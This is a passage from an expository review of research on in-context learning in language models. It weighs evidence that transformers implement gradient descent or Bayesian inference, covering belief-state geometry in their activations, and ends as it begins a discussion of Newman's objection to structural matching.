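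The formula task allows a more direct test of whether the potential is related to a goal. One could keep the prompt's wording and the starting formulas the same, but change the data so that a different formula fits best. If the potential reflects distance from the goal, the order of the heights should change to match the new data. If it reflects how common each formula is in the model's training text, the heights should stay about the same.

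## Is in-context learning gradient descent?

If a model changed its formulas to fit the new data in that test, it would be learning from its prompt, because its weights would not have changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, given the prompt "lamp → pmal, frog → gorf, desk →", a good model will continue with "ksed". The two examples make the model better at the task without changing its weights.

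Training also improves a model through examples, using gradient descent. In 2022 several groups proposed that in-context learning is gradient descent too. In one version, a transformer fits a small model to the examples in its prompt, and this small model exists only in the transformer's activations.

### One step of gradient descent as attention

Suppose that a prompt contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with an output yᵢ, and that the small model predicts w·x for an input x. The weights w belong to the small model, not to the transformer. The squared-error loss is

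L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is (1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves it to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, computes the same thing. It multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then adds up the results. If the keys are xᵢ, the values are yᵢ and the query is x, the output is Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x), and the layer's output matrix can supply the factor η/N.

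Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. If η is 0.2, one gradient step moves w from 0 to 1, halfway to the correct value of 2, and the prediction is 0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 3. A second step would raise the prediction to 4.5. Softmax attention with the same keys, values and query would give about 3.9. It could not reach 6 without further scaling, because its output is a weighted average of the values, and the largest value is 4.

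The identity proves that a transformer layer with certain weights carries out a step of gradient descent. It doesn't show that training produces such weights, even when the model is trained on regression problems like this one, or that language models trained on text learn from their prompts this way.

### Small transformers trained on regression

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) presented the construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* and tested whether training produces it. They trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one output. For each prompt, a new random linear rule generated the outputs. On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate.

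Two different methods could agree on such problems, so von Oswald and colleagues ran two more tests. They rescaled the trained weights and averaged them with the weights from the construction, and the mixture performed as well as either. They also tested the layer on inputs from a wider range than in training, and its errors grew just as those of gradient descent did. These results are good evidence that the layer had learned the construction.

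But the architecture and the task leave few alternatives. Linear attention can only add up products of three numbers, two from an example and one from the query. Reversing the sign of the hidden rule reverses the sign of every yᵢ and of the right answer, so on average only products that contain a single yᵢ can help. The layer's best prediction is therefore Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · Ax) for some matrix A, which is a step of preconditioned gradient descent, where the gradient is multiplied by a matrix.

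Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out the best matrix for inputs that follow a bell curve. With n examples, the step size in a direction where the inputs have variance λᵢ should be

1 / [(1 + 1/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σ λₖ]

With ten examples and two directions of variance 1 and 4, the step sizes are 0.63 and 0.20. The formula predicts how the learned algorithm will change with the training data, which the identity alone can't do. It also shows that the algorithm suits typical prompts, not each particular one. For two examples and a single input of variance 1, the best step size is 0.5. On the doubling problem, this step size overshoots and gives 7.5, because inputs of 1 and 2 are larger than usual.

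The theorem concerns the best possible weights, but Ahn and colleagues report that another team proved that training reaches them.

The evidence for deeper networks is less direct. Transformers with two or five layers of linear attention did better than the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps to even out the curvature of the loss. For the five-layer network, they tuned a learning rate and an input correction for each layer, ten numbers in all. The trained network and GD++ agreed well even on unfamiliar inputs, but averaging their weights now raised the loss. Ahn and colleagues later found that GD++ corresponds to a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero, though they didn't prove that the loss is lowest there.

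A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that runs its own optimisation procedure. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extended the construction to networks that predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to what language models do. Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that language models learn from prompts through similar mechanisms, but they limited their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

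### The claim about language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the stronger claim that GPT models "implicitly" fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. (To fine-tune a model is to train it further on a particular task.) They dropped the softmax and wrote the output of attention for a query q as

(W + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

where W stands for the effect of the rest of the prompt, and vᵢ and kᵢ are the value and key of each token in the examples. Gradient descent on a linear layer changes its weights by a sum of the same form, with error signals in place of the values. Dai and colleagues therefore called the values "meta-gradients".

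The equation holds whether or not the values are errors. In the regression construction, the values are the outputs yᵢ, which are the errors (up to sign) of a model that starts by predicting zero. In a language model, they are whatever the value matrix produces, and the equation would hold even if that matrix were random.

The claim therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues gave two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, up to 32 examples of each of six classification tasks in their prompts. They also fine-tuned the models on the same examples, once and in the same order, changing only the key and value matrices. In-context learning corrected 86% of the wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one.

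These percentages are less impressive given the models' overall accuracy. On the sentiment task SST2, the overlap for the smaller model was 91.8%, but in-context learning got 92.7% of all the questions right. We would expect roughly that overlap if in-context learning succeeded equally often whether or not fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also helped much less, raising accuracy on this task from 70.5% to 73.9%, while in-context learning raised it to 92.7%.

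Dai and colleagues also compared how the two methods changed the outputs of the attention layers. The average similarity between the changes was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0.

### Objections and baselines

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in that measure. It scales every output to length one before subtracting the original output, which is the one the model gives without examples. Part of the original output then remains in both differences and makes them look alike. Two unrelated random changes to the output score 0.25 if each is about 1.7 times as long as the original output. Without the scaling, the average similarity for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

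They then ran the same comparison on a network with random weights, which can't learn in context. Over five tasks, the trained and untrained networks both had an average similarity of about 0.09. On a corrected measure of attention patterns, the trained network scored higher, 0.22 against 0.15, but led on only three of the five tasks. Most of the similarity therefore doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

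Deutch and colleagues also noticed that during in-context learning a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer also depends on the layers after it. They designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. This raised the average similarity of the outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low, and they acknowledge that the larger updates in their version may explain the increase.

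Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected to using the regression results as evidence about language models. The small transformers trained only on lists of examples from one family of problems, so their training directly rewarded in-context learning. Language models train on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples emerges without being an explicit training goal.

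Shen and colleagues' other objection is weaker. They found that LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, has far fewer near-zero weights than von Oswald's construction, which at that size would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero. But rotating the coordinates that represent the tokens would fill in those zeros without changing the calculation, so their absence is weak evidence that the model is doing something else.

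Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of reordering the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch ignores the order, while language models are sensitive to it. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai's experiments, and then the order matters there too. This removes the contradiction in principle. However, Shen and colleagues had also found that, over ten orderings of eight news examples, LLaMA's answers varied considerably more with in-context learning than with fine-tuning by SGD or Adam.

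Finally, Shen and colleagues compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. This is evidence that in-context learning isn't equivalent to the kinds of fine-tuning they tried, which changed either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer and ran for 200 passes. Different fine-tuning runs also disagreed with one another, and the researchers couldn't test every part of the model that might contain a smaller learner.

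These results make Dai's claim hard to defend, but they don't rule out von Oswald's conjecture about language models. As Deutch and colleagues point out, "gradient descent" means different things in the two papers. In Dai's account the transformer in effect updates its own weights, while in von Oswald's it updates a small model represented in its activations.

### Newer identities

There is now an exact version of Dai's equation that keeps the softmax. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider the feed-forward network that follows an attention layer. Let W be its first weight matrix, a the output of attention without the examples, and a + δ the output with them. Changing W by

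ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / (a·a)

has the same effect as including the examples, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). If all of these were single numbers, with W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 1, then ΔW would be 1.5 and both sides would equal 9. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for the design of Google's Gemma models.

Dherin and colleagues note that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. They also write the successive changes to W as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any series of changes can be written that way. For a change G, one can choose a loss whose slope is −G. The required change also differs from one query token to another, so in general no single set of new weights could replace the examples for every query.

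In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes reduced the error in much the same way as fine-tuning did, and pointed in similar directions. This is some evidence that the changes are more than an algebraic identity. But this network was again trained on regression, where other evidence already favoured gradient descent.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, brought the softmax into the original construction. They used classification problems and inputs of length one, for which

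exp(−|xᵢ − x|²/2σ²) = exp(−1/σ²) × exp(xᵢ·x/σ²)

The left-hand side is a standard kernel (a measure of similarity) with width σ. The last factor is what softmax computes before it divides by the total. One step of gradient descent with this kernel adds up the examples' labels, weighted by their similarity to the query. Softmax attention does the same and then divides by the total similarity. Dragutinović and colleagues treat this division as part of the learning rate, which therefore depends on the prompt and the query.

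A statistician could describe the same formula as a weighted vote of nearby examples, without mentioning gradient descent. The two descriptions give identical answers for a single step from zero, so that case can't distinguish them. They could differ over several steps, because each new step of gradient descent would correct the errors left by the last, which a repeated vote need not do.

The experiments show that training can find this solution. With five classes and 100 examples per prompt, a trained softmax layer gave nearly the same probabilities as the formula. But in some training runs, the layer instead learned to attend to the examples furthest from the query and rule out their labels. Dragutinović and colleagues studied only single layers and left the question of deeper networks open.

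Even a network trained to imitate gradient descent may learn something else. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a softmax layer trained to reproduce a step of ordinary gradient descent instead learned a normalised version, which rescales the step.

### Which method do language models use?

Gradient descent learns from errors, so one way to test for it in a language model is to look for those errors. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) does this using a habit that language models share with people. After reading "I gave a book to her", both become more likely to use the same construction again instead of "I gave her a book". The effect is stronger when the verb doesn't usually take that construction, as expected if learning depends on error. A Bayesian reasoner would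 also learn more from a surprising sentence, so the behaviour alone doesn't favour gradient descent.

Zhou and colleagues extracted activation vectors from Llama models that had read such sentences, and added them to the activations of models that hadn't. The vectors contained information about the error, and adding them made the model favour the construction from those sentences. But they didn't reproduce the stronger effect of surprising sentences, so the error information wasn't driving the model's choices in that experiment. The vectors may capture only part of what happens in ordinary in-context learning, so an error-driven process could still exist elsewhere in the model.

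*When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that Yin and Steinhardt found larger models rely mainly on attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. This fits Shen and colleagues' suggestion that a model may recognise a familiar task from the examples and use what it learned in training, instead of learning the task from scratch.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They gave 12 language models sequences of symbols from random processes with a hidden state, and asked for the next symbol. Across 75 processes and prompts of up to 4,096 symbols, they compared the models' predictions with those of several known algorithms. They could rule out one that explicitly estimates the hidden process, because it did much better than the language models on short sequences. Three families remained, including predictors that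 gradient descent can fit to the last few symbols, but none matched the language models in every setting.

Dai, Gao and colleagues then proved that a transformer can implement all three. Because the proof covers all three, it doesn't show which one a model uses. To find out, they changed the models' activations and measured the effect on the predictions. Different processes used different internal representations, and some information about an algorithm could be read from early layers even though later layers didn't use it. A language model may therefore be able to run gradient descent, and even contain the quantities it would need, but produce its answer in another way.

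## Do language models perform Bayesian inference?

For each hidden process in that last experiment, Bayes' rule gives the best possible forecast of the next symbol, whatever algorithm a model uses to compute that forecast. A model could therefore make Bayesian forecasts whether or not it learns from its prompt by gradient descent.

Training gives a reason to expect this. Language models train to lower their log loss, which is −ln q when the model gave probability q to the token that came next. After a given context, the average log loss is

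average log loss = H(p) + KL(p || q)

where p is the true distribution of the next token, q is the model's forecast and H is entropy. The model controls only q, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. If the text came from one of several sources, then

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | source, context) × p(source | context)

summed over the sources. Each source's forecast counts in proportion to the posterior probability of that source, so statisticians call the result the posterior predictive. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove this and point out that it doesn't depend on the network's architecture.

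Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin, flips it, and gets heads. The probability that it is the first kind is now 0.9, so the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. A program could get the same answer without representing the coins at all, by counting how often a head followed a head in many earlier pairs of flips. So if a model's forecasts match the Bayesian ones on data like its training data, that shows training went well, but not how the model makes the forecasts.

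Every language model is also Bayesian in an empty sense. Multiplying a model's successive next-token probabilities gives a probability for every possible text. Each next-token probability is then exactly the conditional probability of that token under this distribution, given the tokens so far. This identity holds even for a network with random weights. The claim that a model is Bayesian becomes testable only when someone specifies the hypotheses whose probabilities the model is supposed to update.

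### Do forecasts drift without new evidence?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) assumes only that the order of the data doesn't matter. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, and typical examples are coin flips and patients in a clinical trial.

Suppose a coin has landed heads twice in three flips, and a reasoner started out thinking that every bias was equally likely. The forecast for the next flip is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), or 3/5. If the fourth flip is a head, the forecast for the fifth rises to 2/3, and if it is a tail, it falls to 1/2. The average of the two, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each one is, is

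3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 3/5

so the reasoner expects the forecast to stay where it is. This is the martingale property. In general, the forecast for any later observation has to equal the forecast for the next one, unless new data arrive.

Now suppose that a model also starts at 3/5 but moves to 0.8 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. The weighted average is 0.68. If this model generates a flip and then reads it, its probability of heads rises on average, even though the made-up flip contains no new information about the coin. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". This error would matter to a drug company that used a language model to fill in the missing half of a trial.

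A theorem by Bruno de Finetti connects the test to Bayesian inference. Under mild conditions, a forecaster who treats the data as exchangeable makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian who thinks each observation comes independently from one fixed but unknown distribution. Every such forecaster has the martingale property, so failing the test rules out this kind of Bayesian inference. Passing it doesn't establish much, since a forecaster who always predicts 60% also passes.

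Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 and GPT-4. In the coin test, they showed a model 50 flips, had it generate many continuations, and checked whether the drift was within the range that a Bayesian forecaster would produce 95% of the time. With continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed in the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common with continuations of 100 flips. In a second test, the models saw 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve and generated 50 more. Every model given this test clearly failed except GPT-3.5, which deviated from the Bayesian forecasts under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a third test, which described 80 patients in words.

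They also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate. For a Bayesian, four times as many flips should roughly halve the uncertainty about the coin. The uncertainty shrank more slowly than that in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. Mistral and the larger version of GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right if the hypothesis is that it is exactly Bayesian, but an approximately Bayesian model could also fail their tests, because small errors can accumulate along a generated sequence. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each coin flip has a 22% chance of going wrong somewhere in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues kept most of their sequences short for this reason. Accumulated error may explain some of the failures in the coin test, but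 it is a weaker explanation for those in the other two tests, where the sequences had only 50 and 40 steps.

A bigger difficulty is that order can matter to a Bayesian reasoner. Somebody may have made up a list of flips in a training text, and people who invent random flips tend to alternate too often. A reasoner who allowed for this would pay attention to order and could fail the test while making the best possible forecasts of text. The results therefore show that the models don't treat the data as exchangeable, which is what the drug company needs to know, but not that the models are poor at weighing the hypotheses that suit their training data.

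GPT-4 also did worse on the coins than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the larger GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that the cause may be instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That would make sense, because the theorem about log loss gives no reason to expect Bayesian forecasts from a model that was later trained for something else.

The main reply, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), accepts that transformers are not exactly Bayesian, since their output depends on token positions and the order of examples can change it. It argues that their forecasts can still be close to Bayesian ones. For example, an average divergence of 0.001 bits per flip adds up to only one bit over 1,000 flips. This is a fair point, because a test with enough samples will detect even a trivial drift. Users need to know how large the drift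 is in their application.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) takes the failures to mean that a transformer can learn to predict as a Bayesian would, but only if its training environment encourages it. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the test and reports a stabilisation that makes a language model's forecasts coherent in the martingale sense. This property is weaker than exchangeability, so the order of the data could still affect the forecasts. The models that Falck and colleagues tested all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

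### Tasks with a known answer

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for ordinary text, so Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks where the posterior is known. They call these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels".

In one task, each sequence uses a new code that gives each of 20 symbols its own translation. The network sees some symbols with their translations and has to translate another. The Bayesian forecast gives equal probability to every translation that hasn't appeared yet, so after 15 pairs, each of the remaining five has a probability of 20%. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so the network can't have memorised them.

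The second task used a hidden Markov model, a process with a hidden state that changes at random and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. Each process had five states and five symbols. Each sequence began with a description of a new process, and the network then had to track the state for 20 steps.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the entropy of each forecast with the entropy of the Bayesian one. The average error was 0.003 bits for the codes and 0.000075 bits for the hidden process. They also checked the KL divergence between the full distributions, because two different forecasts can have the same entropy. It was below 0.001 in both tasks. A feed-forward network of the same size, which received the whole sequence at once but had no attention, was off by 1.85 bits for the codes and 0.41 bits for the hidden process.

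The code task is easier than the number of codes suggests, because a network can forecast correctly without weighing any codes. It only has to rule out the translations that have already appeared and give the rest equal probability. The hidden process is a better test because the right answer depends on combining the whole sequence with probabilities the network has never seen. When Agarwal and colleagues lengthened the sequences from 20 steps to 50, the error grew almost 400-fold, but only to 0.029 bits. A network that had only learned what to do at each of the first 20 positions would probably have failed completely.

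They also compared four kinds of network on these tasks and on a memory task, in which the network has to recall which item went with a given cue:

| Network | Code error (bits) | Hidden process error (bits) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Mamba and the LSTM read a sequence one token at a time and carry a summary forward, without attention. Mamba followed the hidden process better than the transformer did, so attention isn't necessary for Bayesian forecasts. The transformer in this comparison was about the same size as the one that reached an error of 0.000075 bits, but its error was about 650 times larger, so precision evidently depends heavily on the details of the setup.

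Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about something that changes, and looking things up by content. This explanation is plausible, but because each ability was tested with only one task, it is hard to distinguish from a description of the scores. Three very different machines also gave nearly the same answers on the codes, as one would expect if log loss determines the answer but not the method.

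Experiments that removed parts of the transformer trained on codes provide some evidence about its method. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important. These results show that the network needs those parts, but not that it uses them for Bayesian inference, because a small network may need all its layers for any difficult calculation.

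### Choosing between kinds of rule

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the Bayesian forecast, and in some wind tunnels it didn't. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) gave networks sequences that might follow a simple rule or an arbitrary code. In one version, half the sequences were "rotations" of the numbers 0 to 15, which add the same amount to every number and wrap round at 16.

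A Bayesian should quickly favour the simple rule. Suppose the first two pairs both fit a shift of 3. If the rule is a rotation, the first pair sets the shift and the second is certain to fit it. If the rule is an arbitrary code, the second pair has a 1 in 15 chance of fitting. The odds are therefore 15 to 1 in favour of a rotation after two pairs, and 210 to 1 if a third pair also fits.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to do this with an average error of 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed from one sequence to the next, and put a key to the meanings at the start of each one. The Bayesian forecast is the same apart from the labels, but the error rose to 1.28 bits. A network more than 100 times larger still had an error of 1.17 bits. When the symbols' meanings stayed fixed, the error was only 0.009 bits.

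The network could have used the key, since a network trained only to decode symbols with it was always right. But a network trained to decode a symbol, add a known amount and encode the result was right only 18.6% of the time, so the difficulty lay in combining the steps.

Rules that don't need arithmetic caused no such trouble. In a "pairing" rule, if 3 goes to 9 then 9 goes to 3, and a network can check this by matching symbols, whatever they mean. The error was about 0.01 bits both with numbers and with changing symbols. But networks failed on rules of the form ax + b even with ordinary numbers, and a ninefold increase in network size made no difference. Dalal and colleagues didn't try the gradual training schedule that had helped with rotations, so these rules may still be learnable.

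These failures count against the idea that a transformer has a general ability to apply Bayes' rule to whatever hypotheses suit the data. It learns particular calculations, which give the Bayesian answer for some sets of hypotheses. We could excuse almost any failure as Bayesian by choosing the prior after seeing the forecasts. For example, the failed network did learn to rule out outputs that had already been used, and its forecasts were roughly those of a Bayesian reasoner who gives rotations zero prior probability.

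Dalal and colleagues also put the pairing task to five commercial language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' forecasts became more certain with more evidence, as they should, but their errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits. These figures are rough because the researchers could see only the five most probable tokens for some models and estimated the probabilities from 20 samples for others.

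The comparison is also unfair to the language models. The prompt specified that the function was one-to-one, but not that half of the functions were pairings. A Bayesian who thought pairings were rare would need more evidence to favour one, and would be marked wrong on this test. The five models tested are also no longer current.

### Do larger models use the same geometry?

In the wind tunnels, the value vectors in a transformer's last layer formed a curve, ordered by how uncertain the forecast was. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) looked for similar patterns in models such as Pythia, Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

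They found that these vectors also tended to vary in a few main directions, though on mixed prompts the top two accounted for between 14% and nearly 100% of the variation. In the three models they examined most closely, the vectors' positions along the main direction correlated with the entropy of the forecast, with a magnitude of 0.32 to 0.59. On mathematics prompts, where they expected a cleaner pattern, the correlation was weaker in all three, and as low as 0.14 in one. Some correlation is unsurprising, because activations near the end of any network carry information about its forecast.

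Agarwal and colleagues also report that the columns of the key matrices are unusually close to right angles, which they interpret as separate directions for separate hypotheses. But the columns are further from right angles than random vectors would be. Their average cosine was 0.11 to 0.13 in most layers of Pythia-410M, while the paper's formula gives about 0.025 for independent random vectors of the same length. Training may have made the columns less alike, since the average was 0.35 to 0.45 for Pythia models before training.

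One test gave five models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and compared their forecasts with a Bayesian calculation. The average error in entropy was 0.23 bits for the best model and 0.59 for the worst, where complete uncertainty between two answers is one bit. The calculation ignores what the words mean. A model that already knows that "happy" is positive has good reason to give a different answer, so part of the gap may come from knowledge rather than poor inference.

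The most informative experiment removed the uncertainty direction from Pythia-410M at five layers. The correlation between that direction and the entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's agreement with the Bayesian calculation changed by less than 1%. Removing a random direction improved the agreement. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction is a "representational trace" of inference and doesn't carry it out. The experiment doesn't establish that the process leaving the trace is Bayesian, so even this conclusion may be too strong.

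### A fractal predicted in advance

A more surprising prediction came from computational mechanics, a theory of what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the theory to predict a geometric pattern inside a trained transformer, then looked for it in the residual stream. The residual stream is the list of numbers that represents a token as it passes through the network, and each layer adds to those numbers.

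Their main example was Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states, which we can call A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its current state or moves to another, then emits one of three letters. In a version used in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), it stays 70% of the time and moves to each of the other states 15% of the time. Each state emits its own letter 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time.

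An observer who sees only the letters first gives each state a probability of 1/3. After the letter A, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Before the next letter, the observer allows for a possible move, which changes them to 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. If the next letter is B, the observer multiplies these by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17.

Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Updating on the letter A maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted one nearer A's corner, and the other letters do the same for their corners. Longer sequences apply these maps repeatedly, making copies within copies, so the points form a fractal.

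Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter and recorded the 64 numbers in its residual stream after the last layer. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of those numbers that best matched the observer's probabilities, and the projection showed the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the regression couldn't have produced it from just any network. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they randomly shuffled the probabilities among the sequences, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

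These controls are good, but in Mess3 the fractal can't separate beliefs about the state from predictions of the next letter. With the numbers above, the probability that the next letter is A is

0.26 + 0.22 × (probability that the state is A)

and the same holds for B and C. A plot of correct next-letter predictions is therefore the same fractal, only smaller. A network that predicts the next letter well has to contain that information, though it needn't arrange it so that a linear regression can find it.

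Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they don't. Suppose an observer knows where a group of three begins and has just seen its first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer has to remember the first to predict the third. The theory gives 36 possible beliefs for this process, many with the same next-bit prediction.

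The transformer represented those beliefs differently. Distances between the beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between their representations, while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for 31%. The pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers, which gives a regression more inputs. But the extra inputs can't explain why the fit also improved as training lowered the loss.

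Good prediction doesn't require this arrangement. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The result could therefore have come out differently, so it is evidence about what training produces. But it is evidence about what information the network represents, not how the network calculates it. Shai and colleagues say they didn't directly test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updating.

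### How attention approximates the update

Piotrowski and colleagues examined the calculation itself in a one-layer transformer. The residual stream contained the expected fractal after the feed-forward network, but a different one between attention and the feed-forward network.

They explained this by the limits of attention. Bayes' rule works through the letters in order, and the effect of each letter depends on what the observer believed just before it. A single attention layer has to deal with all the earlier letters at once and can only add up their contributions. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore proposed that it starts from the probabilities before any letter and adds a separate correction for each one:

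belief = P(state now) + Σ [P(state now | one letter) − P(state now)]

For the letters A and then B, the correction for the A is +0.15 for state A and −0.07 for each of the other two states. The correction for the B is +0.27 for state B and −0.13 for each of the other two. Adding both corrections to 1/3 gives 0.35 for state A, 0.53 for state B and 0.13 for the third state, compared with the exact answer of 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. The feed-forward network then turns this approximation into the exact answer.

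The formula also predicts how attention falls with distance. If the probability of moving to each of the other states is x, the influence of a letter is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step, or 0.55 when x is 0.15. The measured attention weights fell at about this rate, largely regardless of which letters were in the sequence.

The most demanding prediction concerns processes that usually change state. When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so a letter that makes a state more likely now makes it less likely one step later and more likely again after two. One attention head can't represent this alternation because softmax can't produce negative weights, so Piotrowski and colleagues predicted that the network would need a second head. With one head, the network performed worse and represented the beliefs incompletely, but with two it learned the predicted solution, in which the heads contribute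 in opposite directions.

This is the strongest evidence in this section about a mechanism, because the theory predicted what a change to the architecture would do. Attention computes an approximation that ignores how the letters interact, and the feed-forward network corrects it in a way that Piotrowski and colleagues haven't fully described, so the mechanism isn't Bayes' rule applied letter by letter. The formula fits closely when each state emits its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, and gradually less well outside that range. It's fair to say that this network computes Bayesian beliefs if "Bayesian" describes the result rather than the steps.

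### Beliefs in larger models and more natural text

Researchers have since found similar geometry in more complicated settings. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two hidden processes that influence each other. A linear regression on its activations accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in the correct beliefs about each process.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested off-the-shelf language models instead of specially trained networks. It gave them sequences from hidden Markov models and examined their activations after at least 15,000 tokens. Linear regressions could recover the beliefs from these activations too. The paper also checked whether the activations contained anything beyond the next-token prediction. For Mess3 they didn't, which is correct because the beliefs and the next-token prediction are equivalent for that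 process.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text instead of abstract symbols. One model wrote documents while being steered by a hidden variable that moved between eight states arranged in a ring. A second model trained on the documents without access to the variable. Its activations contained a noisier version of the beliefs an ideal observer would have.

Most of that match didn't depend on knowing how the variable changed. A control model that had seen the eight states equally often, but hadn't learned which state tends to follow which, scored within about 0.08 of the trained model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. After enough text from one state, a model can recognise the state from the text alone, and an ideal observer is nearly certain of it too. The paper attributes only the remaining 0.08 to the trained model's knowledge of which state tends to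 follow which.

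## Can a network be matched to any algorithm?

Researchers who looked for an ideal observer's beliefs in a network's activations had to translate one set of numbers into another, and they used the translation that fitted best. With enough freedom to choose the translation, a researcher can make almost anything fit. Philosophers faced this problem long before there were neural networks to interpret.

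### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know hardly anything about that world.

Two systems have the same structure, in Russell's sense, if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. We can map the group by drawing a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances. If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pairs know each other, the map is a ring.

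For any four coins, we can list four pairs that form a ring and call two coins "related" if their pair is on the list. The same works for any four things, so the claim that some relation arranges them in a ring gives no information beyond their number. But the claim that acquaintance arranges four people in a ring is informative, because it could be false.

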